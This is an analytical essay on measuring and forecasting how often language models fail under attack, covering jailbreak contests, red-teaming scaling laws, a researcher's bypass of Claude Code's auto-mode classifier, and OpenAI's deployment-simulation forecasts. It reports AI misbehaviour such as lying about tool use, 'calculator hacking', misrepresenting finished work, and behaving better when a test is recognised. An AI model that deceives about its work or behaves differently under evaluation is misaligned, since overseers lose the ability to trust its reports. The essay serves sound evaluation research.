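The rate also depends on who is attacking. In Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, broke a model. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The participants averaged well over 1,000 attempts each, so differences in skill must explain much of why so few succeeded, though many people probably made only a few attempts. The successful participants averaged 133 breaks each. A contest with the same models but only the most skilled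 participants would have produced a much higher success rate.

Automated attackers vary too. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models and found that more capable models are better attackers, and that the success rate depended on the gap in capability between attacker and target. Using the same attacker to test each new model will therefore tend to make newer models look safer, even if real attackers have upgraded as well.

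The effort behind a "try" also varies. The contest counts each user message as an attempt, while the tracker's benchmarks include attacks that take several turns. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four kinds of attack by the computing power they use, and finds that success rises quickly at first and then levels off. In Biroli's model, trying a new wording and sampling another answer to the same wording are equally useful at first, but further answers to one wording eventually bring diminishing returns.

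The setting can matter more than the model. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) reports that after 200 tries, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 had a 78.6% success rate in the graphical interface but 0% in a restricted coding environment. The measured rate also depends on the grader. On the same answers from Biroli's tests, one grader flagged 4.4% and another 0.3%, a gap of 1.2 nines.

Two rates are comparable when all of this is the same. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. That is a gain of 0.4 nines against those attacks at 15 attempts. It doesn't imply the same gain at 1,000 attempts, or against attacks designed for Opus 5.

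### A score of 0.00% and a new kind of attack

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many users of Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode, a classifier reviews each action and blocks risky ones, so the user doesn't have to approve every step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection attacks, which place malicious instructions in outside content. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable feature of OpenAI's coding agent.

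If all 720 runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.42% by the rule of three, or 2.4 nines. If the ten runs of each scenario always agreed, there would be only 72 independent results, and the limit would be 4.1%, or 1.4 nines. The true limit is between these two.

The test also provides little evidence about auto mode's effect. With safeguards off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it corresponds to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. At that rate, the test would have recorded zero successes about 14% of the time even if auto mode had no effect.

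Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described on his blog, Embrace The Red, a way to break auto mode with Claude Opus 5. Three versions of the attack succeeded in 3 of 5, 3 of 5 and 4 of 5 runs, according to Cyber Security News. With so few runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for 3 of 5 is wide, from 15% to 95%. But its lower end is still well above the 4.1% upper limit from the 72 scenarios, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

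The two results are compatible because the limits apply only to further scenarios from the same source. As Willison (2026) noted after a reader's correction, Rehberger's attack wasn't a prompt injection in the usual sense, because the model never obeyed malicious instructions from outside. A sample of prompt injections would not have included it, even if Trajectory Labs had run 720,000 attempts instead of 720. Willison had similarly said in June that 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts gave no guarantee against a more sophisticated approach. If those attempts were independent, they would show 3.3 nines, but only against the people and methods behind them.

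Anthropic's page reports two other tests of the same safeguard. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the clearly dangerous commands the researchers had inserted. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks, and auto mode's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic had seen some of those attacks while strengthening it.

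| What got past auto mode | Share | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection scenarios | 0 of 720 | At least 1.4 to 2.4 |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | 7% | 1.2 |
| Dangerous commands in the study | 116 of 1,053 (11%) | 1.0 |
| Rehberger's attacks, three versions combined | 10 of 15 (67%) | 0.2 |

None of these figures is auto mode's general failure rate. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't describe real traffic and says that auto mode does not eliminate risk. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that the real security boundary is isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and the network. That position is reasonable, but readers could easily have taken a published score of 0.00% as a stronger promise.

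### Measuring attacks by cost or time

An alternative is to report how much effort it takes to find a working attack. The simplest case connects directly to nines. If each try costs *c* and succeeds independently with probability *p* = 10^(−*k*), the expected cost of one success is

*c* / *p* = *c* · 10^*k*.

At one cent per try, an attacker spends $100 on average to cause a failure on a request with four nines of reliability (one failure in 10,000 tries), and each additional nine multiplies that cost by ten.

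The average number of tries needed to break a request, taken across many requests, can be misleading. With a beta distribution, it is infinite whenever α is 1 or less, and Feng and colleagues say common attacks often fall in that range. In the worked example with α = 0.4, half of the requests break within about 17 tries, but the most resistant ones make the average infinite. The median, or the number of tries needed to break 90% of requests, avoids this problem.

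The research organisation FAR.AI ranks models by attack cost in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) describes tests of four leading models under identical conditions that aimed to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A dollar figure includes the cost of adapting, which a success rate per try leaves out. It also makes the weakest model easy to identify. If breaking one model costs $100 and breaking another costs $100,000, an attacker who can use either has to spend only $100, and another nine of reliability in the stronger model doesn't change that.

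The UK AI Security Institute has measured how well models resist attack by how long its team takes to find a universal jailbreak, which works across the many interactions that a harmful project needs. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about 10 minutes to break and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours, but that the institute had broken every model it had tried. Davies credits the improvement more to targeted investment by developers than to greater intelligence in the models. The improvement was also uneven. On one model, the team needed about five hours for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

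The 42-fold rise is encouraging, but it compares only two searches. If search times followed an exponential distribution, two observations that far apart would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600. The team also broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes excludes the time someone else spent inventing the attack. Davies himself calls time a rough metric.

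Cost and time share a deeper weakness as measures, because an attack only has to be discovered once. If finding a universal jailbreak costs $10,000 and 10,000 people then copy it, each success costs about a dollar. The cost of breaking a model can also drop suddenly when somebody publishes a method, even though the model hasn't changed. A cost estimate therefore needs a date and a list of the attacks that were already public.

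### The case for and against nines under adaptive attack

The case against nines is that a failure rate is only defined for a given distribution of inputs, and an adaptive attacker chooses inputs after seeing how the model behaves. Suppose a service receives 1,000 attacks a day and has three nines against them, so about one succeeds. A new jailbreak that works 70% of the time then spreads to 1% of the attacks. It adds about seven successes a day, and the service falls to 2.1 nines even though the model hasn't changed. Davies expects attacks to become more complex as defences improve, at least where attackers are dedicated.

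This is a strong argument against quoting nines as a fixed property of a model, but a less persuasive one against using them for a stated group of attackers. Most people in Gray Swan's contest never broke anything, and many real attackers will copy old methods. A developer who raises reliability against known attacks from two nines to four stops 99% of the attacks by such people that would otherwise have succeeded. Nines are also useful when the developer controls the number of tries. In the worked example with a beta distribution, account limits that hold an attacker to 10 tries leave 59% of requests unbroken, compared with 11% at 1,000 tries.

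A nines figure is therefore fairest as a conditional claim, such as "1.7 nines within 15 tries, against this set of attacks, as of this date". A separate figure for how much effort skilled people needed to find a new attack would cover part of what the first figure leaves out. The UK team has succeeded on every model it tested, which is a 100% attack success rate and zero nines for each model, so only the effort it needed can distinguish one model from another.

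## Predicting failure rates for a new model version

The curves in the previous section describe models that people can already attack. A developer about to release a new version has no record of how it behaves in use, so they have to predict its failure rate. The simplest method is to assume that the new version will fail at the same rate as the last one, which takes no extra work and is surprisingly hard to improve on. The developer can also extend a trend through earlier versions or through models of different sizes, or run the new model on conversations that people had with the old one and count the failures.

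### Reliability growth models

Engineers have extended trends in failure rates since the 1960s. In 1964 J. T. Duane of General Electric noticed a pattern in machines that engineers test, repair after each failure and test again. The average failure rate so far tends to fall along a straight line on logarithmic axes. If *F* is the number of failures in a total test time *t*,

*F* / *t* = *K* · *t*^(−α).

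The current failure rate is this average multiplied by 1 − α. Suppose a chatbot fails in 20 of its first 10,000 test conversations, its developers fix each fault, and α is 0.4. The average rate is 0.2% and the current rate is 0.12%, or 2.9 nines. After 100,000 conversations the current rate would be about 0.05%, or 3.3 nines, because each tenfold increase in testing adds α nines.

In the 1970s Larry Crow, at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned Duane's line into a statistical model. In the Crow-AMSAA model, failures arrive at random at a rate of λβ*t*^(β − 1), where β is 1 − α. If *n* failures occur at times *t*₁ to *t*ₙ in a test of length *T*, the estimate of β is

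β̂ = *n* / Σ ln(*T*/*tᵢ*).

The system is improving if the value is below 1 and getting worse if it is above 1. Unlike a line drawn through points, the model also gives confidence limits.

Both models assume one continuing system whose faults disappear as people fix them. That is a fair description of a product whose developers patch its filters but leave the language model unchanged. Retraining breaks the assumption because it changes the whole model at once and can bring back old failures or create new ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports how often four successive GPT-5 models misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations. Across nine categories of disallowed content and three version changes, the failure rate rose in 14 of 27 comparisons. No reliability growth curve fits the rate of hateful responses, which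 went from 11.4 per 100,000 to 38.0, then 17.8, then 39.0.

### Regressions on size and capability

Instead of time, a trend can follow the size of the model. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked ten models of the Pythia family, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, which they had trained for simple classification tasks. For each model they fitted

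log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = *a* · log₁₀ κ + *b*,

where ρ is the attack success rate and κ the computing power spent on the attack. When successes are rare, tenfold more computing costs the defender *a* nines. This relation was smooth for nearly every model.

Attack success did not change smoothly with model size, and the effect of size differed between tasks. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a fiftyfold increase in size made attacks more successful, and on a task about word length, size made no difference. These models had no safety training. When Howe and colleagues trained them on examples of attacks, the larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given attack success rate, but more computing power.

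*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the Pythia data to estimate how much computing power the defender needs to bring attack success below 10%. The computing power needed grew as the 0.60 power of model size (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much computing for defence, while its original training would take ten times as much. This is encouraging, but only for one attack on small classifiers. In a pilot on larger Qwen2.5 models, the exponent was −0.05 for truthfulness and 0.48 for the risky dispositions that models state. The estimate for sycophancy was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to classify.

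Canale also proves that fits on small models tend to be too optimistic when several risks add up. Suppose that correcting one risk takes 10 · *N*^0.5 units of work and correcting another takes *N*^1.2, where *N* is size relative to the smallest model. Near *N* = 1, the total grows with an exponent of about 0.56. By *N* = 1,000, the second risk accounts for most of the work and the exponent is 1.15.

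A benchmark score can take the place of size. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, extended the study of attacking and target models mentioned in the previous section to more than 600 pairs. They measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The capability gap δ is the attacker's log-odds of a correct answer minus the target's. For a typical target they give

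ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = 1.73 · δ − 0.79.

They use this line to forecast how a human attacker, with an assumed score of 89.8%, would do against future models. Their appendix also lists a separate fit for each target. Without the four early Llama models that the forecast leaves out, the median slope in that list is 1.45 and the median intercept is +1.23, which gives very different forecasts:

| Target's benchmark score | Attack success, published line | Attack success, medians of the listed fits |
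|---|---|---|
| 89.8% | 31% | 77% |
| 95% | 11% | 53% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 9.3% |

The two forecasts in the last row differ by more than one nine. Neither is well supported, because each success rate came from 50 harmful requests with up to 25 tries at each, and the lowest nonzero rate such a test can record is 2%.

The trend looks real, since the fits explained 64% of the variance in log-odds on average, and success fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker. But the intercepts vary so much that capability alone is a poor predictor of a particular model's attack success rate. When attacker and target are equally capable, the fitted rate is 1.6% for Llama-2-7B and 95% for Qwen-2.5-32B. Panfilov and colleagues attribute such differences to safety training, which a developer can change from one version to the next.

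Safety can also improve with model size for reasons that have little to do with caution. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), larger models produced more workable robot plans. Across the 18 open models tested, the share of safe plans rose with size about half as fast as the share of workable plans, and the models' tendency to plan safely rose only a sixth as fast. Most of the gain in safety came from the increase in workable plans.

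A model's size predicts some quantities well. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) studies small classifiers that read a model's internal activations to detect unsafe behaviour. Scaling laws fitted to the smallest models in a family predicted the classifier's error on the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. That is accurate enough for an error rate of 20%, but not for a failure rate of 0.1% (0.001), because the margin is twenty times the rate itself.

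### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI's method avoids trends by running the new model before its release. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw conversations at random from recent use of the old model. Cut each one off after a randomly chosen message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
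4. Fix the instructions for a grader in each category, and use the share of responses it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Each trial is a single response. The team tracked 20 categories of failure, 11 of them disallowed content such as harassment or encouragement of self-harm. The other nine included inventing facts, lying about tools and claiming to work in the background. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses. The data covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and excluded business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files.

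The first set of old conversations came from GPT-5, so the method produced forecasts for three releases, or 60 pairs of category and release. Forecast and actual rates were correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, or 0.18 nines.

A high correlation here is only weak evidence of a good forecast, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others in every version. A forecaster who knew only that invented facts are common and support for extremism is rare would also get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates for the 20 categories give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for carrying over the GPT-5.2 rates.

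Predicting the direction of change is a fairer test. The team compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among disallowed-content categories whose failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). The simulation was right in all five cases where the methods differed. Three of these were in the extremism category, where the challenging prompts produced no failures with any version and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. Across all 27 changes, including smaller ones, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

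For GPT-5.4, the simulation's prediction was closer to the actual rate than the previous version's rate was in 11 of 20 categories. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Williams and colleagues reasonably care most about large changes. But a developer learns which categories changed a lot only after release, and choosing those categories afterwards favors the simulation, because they are the ones where the previous version's rate is furthest off.

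### The 21-fold miss

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses (4.8 nines), but the actual rate was 35.2 (3.5 nines). GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better forecast.

To find the cause, the team also ran GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations. Write *r*(5.4 on 5.2) for its rate on the old model's conversations, *r*(5.4 on 5.4) for its rate on its own, and *r*(5.4) for the rate in actual use. The error then splits into two factors:

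*r*(5.4 on 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 on 5.2) / *r*(5.4 on 5.4)] · [*r*(5.4 on 5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

The first factor measures how much the conversations changed between versions. The second measures how far the simulated environment, including its tools, differs from the real one. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including this one. If the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that the test and the live product generated responses through different software. They have since corrected this. If they are right about the cause, later forecasts should be better, but the published results don't yet show it.

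The method's main success in finding new failures was also with calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The automated search of simulated conversations would have found it before release, but this was a retrospective test on one fairly common behaviour.

### Two ways to score a forecast

The team mostly describes accuracy by a symmetric multiplicative error, which is the larger of the forecast and the actual rate divided by the smaller. Its logarithm is the distance between them in nines. They apply Jeffreys smoothing to the counts first. For the formal tests they used the binomial negative log-likelihood instead. If *K* of *N* responses fail, a forecast *p* receives the loss

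−[*K* · ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) · ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

Writing θ for the observed rate *K*/*N*, the loss in excess of a perfect forecast is approximately, for rare failures,

θ · [ln(θ/*p*) − 1 + *p*/θ].

The part in brackets depends only on the ratio between forecast and outcome, but the θ in front gives common failures more weight. A twofold underestimate costs a hundred times as much at 100 failures per 100,000 as at one. The two scores therefore disagree when one method does well on rare failures and another on common ones, as happened with GPT-5.4 (rates per 100,000 responses):

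| Failure | Actual rate | Last version's rate | Simulation | Simulation's multiplicative error | Simulation's loss minus that of the last rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 322.3 | 267.7 | 127.2 | 2.5 | +0.00100 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 65.0 | 198.2 | 1.04 | −0.00097 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 11.0 | 1.7 | 21 | +0.00057 |
| Other 17 categories together | | | | | +0.00005 |

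The 2.5-fold error on invented facts lowered the simulation's likelihood score more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking did. The simulation's overall likelihood score was worse than that of a forecast that reused the last version's rate. Its average error was slightly smaller, at 0.24 nines compared with 0.26.

Under the likelihood score, a forecaster minimises the expected loss by stating the true probability, and the score allows for the noise in small counts. However, it penalises overestimates more than underestimates of the same factor. A forecast ten times too high adds 6.7 θ to the expected loss and one ten times too low adds 1.4 θ, whereas most safety teams would want the larger penalty to fall on underestimates. Publishing both scores, along with the counts, lets readers apply their own weights.

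### Which forecasts came before the results

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which supply 40 of the 60 pairs behind the correlation of 0.91, were retrospective. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 went through three stages. In this table, a win is a category in which the simulation had the lower loss, and *p* is the p-value from a one-sided test of its average loss.

| Stage | What the team knew | Wins against the last version's rate | Wins against challenging prompts |
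|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026 | Registered before release | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (*p* = 0.13) |
| 20 April 2026 | Revised after release, before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes | 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) |
| Final analysis | Baselines corrected after seeing the outcomes | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) |

In April the team replaced its forecasts because it had made the simulation more realistic, but it kept the same categories, hypotheses and tests. In the final stage, it corrected two mistakes in the baselines. A programming error had made the challenging prompts look worse, and someone had mistyped the GPT-5.2 rate for invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation, OpenAI's own method, so correcting them speaks well of the team.

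OpenAI's summary calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered", but strictly that applies only to the March forecasts, and the headline results use the April ones. The paper is more exact. According to the paper, the final comparison with challenging prompts should not count as confirmation, even though *p* is below 0.05. The simulation did not show a statistically significant advantage over the last version's rate at any stage.

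The team also registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's traffic above a detectable-incidence threshold. They assumed that their search finds any new behaviour with at least 10 cases in the sample, and allowed for up to 10 new behaviours. To keep the total chance of missing one at 5%, each may have at most a 0.5% chance of producing fewer than 10 cases. The threshold θ* is therefore the rate at which

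P(fewer than 10 cases in *N* responses) = 0.05 / 10.

With *N* at about 700,000, this gives a rate of 0.00286%, or 4.5 nines, at which one would expect 20 cases. The search found nothing new, so the prediction held. This result supports 4.5 nines only if the search notices every behaviour with 10 cases among 700,000 responses, and the one known example, calculator hacking, was much more common than that.

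### A line through three versions

The published rates also allow a test of the second approach, extending a trend. Convert the rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to nines and number the versions 1, 2 and 3. If the nines are *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, the least-squares line predicts

*y*₄ = (4*y*₃ + *y*₂ − 2*y*₁) / 3

for GPT-5.4. For hateful responses, the three values are 3.94, 3.42 and 3.75, so the forecast is 3.51 nines. The actual figure was 3.41. These are the results for all nine categories, with errors in nines:

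| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Line's forecast | GPT-5.4 | Line's error | Last rate's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 6.00 | 4.70 | 5.10 | 4.36 | 4.34 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 4.62 | 4.03 | 4.14 | 3.79 | 3.91 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Hate | 3.94 | 3.42 | 3.75 | 3.51 | 3.41 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Harassment | 3.49 | 3.15 | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.20 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
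| Violent wrongdoing | 3.45 | 3.71 | 3.60 | 3.74 | 3.80 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Graphic violence | 4.11 | 3.95 | 3.94 | 3.83 | 3.86 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 3.51 | 3.63 | 3.88 | 4.04 | 3.94 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Other sexual content | 3.16 | 3.28 | 3.05 | 3.06 | 2.96 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Self-harm | 4.25 | 4.26 | 4.30 | 4.32 | 4.43 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The line is more accurate than the last rate in six of nine categories, with an average error of 0.09 nines against 0.22. The deployment simulation had an average error of 0.17 nines on the same categories and was closer than the line in only three. The line therefore seems to outperform the simulation, although it takes only a minute with a calculator and the simulation needs hundreds of thousands of new responses.

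Six wins in nine categories is weak evidence that the method works, because tossing a coin for each category would produce six or more wins 25% of the time. The same method did badly one release earlier. In seven of nine categories, a line through GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 predicts GPT-5.2's failure rate less accurately than reusing GPT-5.1's rate does, and its average error is 0.53 nines against 0.17. For extremism, the line predicts 40 failures per 100,000, but the actual rate was 0.8 per 100,000.

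Some of the wins also depend on very few events. GPT-5's extremism rate of 0.1 per 100,000 probably comes from a single response. The rate before rounding could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15. The line's forecast for GPT-5.4 is 6.9 per 100,000 at the low end of that range and 3.3 at the high end. For self-harm, the line and the last rate differ by only 0.02 nines, while the GPT-5.2 rate of 5.0 per 100,000 would have a standard error of about 0.14 nines if it came from about 10 failures in 200,000 responses.

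Extrapolating a line also magnifies such noise. If the three values have independent errors of the same size, the forecast's error is √(16 + 1 + 4)/3, or about 1.5, times as large, while using the last rate as the forecast leaves the error unchanged. Three points also leave only one degree of freedom for judging how well a line fits. The formal 95% prediction interval for hateful responses is 3.5 nines plus or minus 8. OpenAI's conversion of challenging-prompt scores to real rates has the same weakness, since it fits a line to three earlier versions in each category.

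### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a dataset of about a million conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final responses to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

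In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) added two older models and compared rates in 19 categories. The rates spanned four orders of magnitude, and 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The correlation was 0.65. That is a good result for conversations this old. It lets an outsider tell a failure with three nines from one with five, but not from one with 3.5.

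The forecasts were much worse for six categories connected with agents and tools, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work. The average multiplicative error in these categories was about 37 times as large as in the others, though a few extreme cases probably inflate that average, since nearly all forecasts were within a factor of 11. The larger errors make sense because WildChat contains little tool use and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

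Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, and that reasoning helps a grader recognise deception. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse. Sample size is another limit. By the rule of three, a sample of 100,000 responses can easily miss a failure that occurs in less than about 0.003% of responses.

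### What breaks a trend

New training can reverse a trend without warning. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the five-judge study described earlier, tested three successive Anthropic models with two kinds of attack, making 15,652 attempts against each model. The success rate fell from 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Claude Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Extrapolating the improvement would have predicted 1.3% for Fable 5.1, and assuming no change would have predicted 2.7%. Franco used a newer attacking model for the last round, which may explain part of the rise but seems unlikely to explain all of it, because one-shot persuasion became 18 times as successful while attacks that search through many wordings became less than twice as successful.

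New tools create situations that old conversations don't contain, and the simulation has to imitate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using a second language model to imitate the tools. At first, a third model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the second model could consult the original session, the code as it was then, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But imitating existing tools realistically doesn't show what people will ask for once a new tool exists.

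Users change too, even while the model stays the same. In the typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed system prompts during those weeks, so users account for only part of the variation. Sampling the most recent conversations should help, but a new product that attracts different people could still make the forecast wrong.

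A change of grader can look like a change in the model. If a new grader's false-alarm rate is 0.02 percentage points higher, the measured failure rate rises from 10 to 30 per 100,000. OpenAI had to recompute GPT-5's scores on the challenging prompts because its graders had changed since the original system card. A developer that keeps the old responses can regrade every version with the same grader.

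Finally, a model may behave better when it recognises a test. If each version recognises tests more often than the last, the measured failure rate can fall while the rate in real use stays the same. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. This is a strong reason to base forecasts on real conversations, at least for ordinary chat, even when carrying over the last rate would have been just as accurate.
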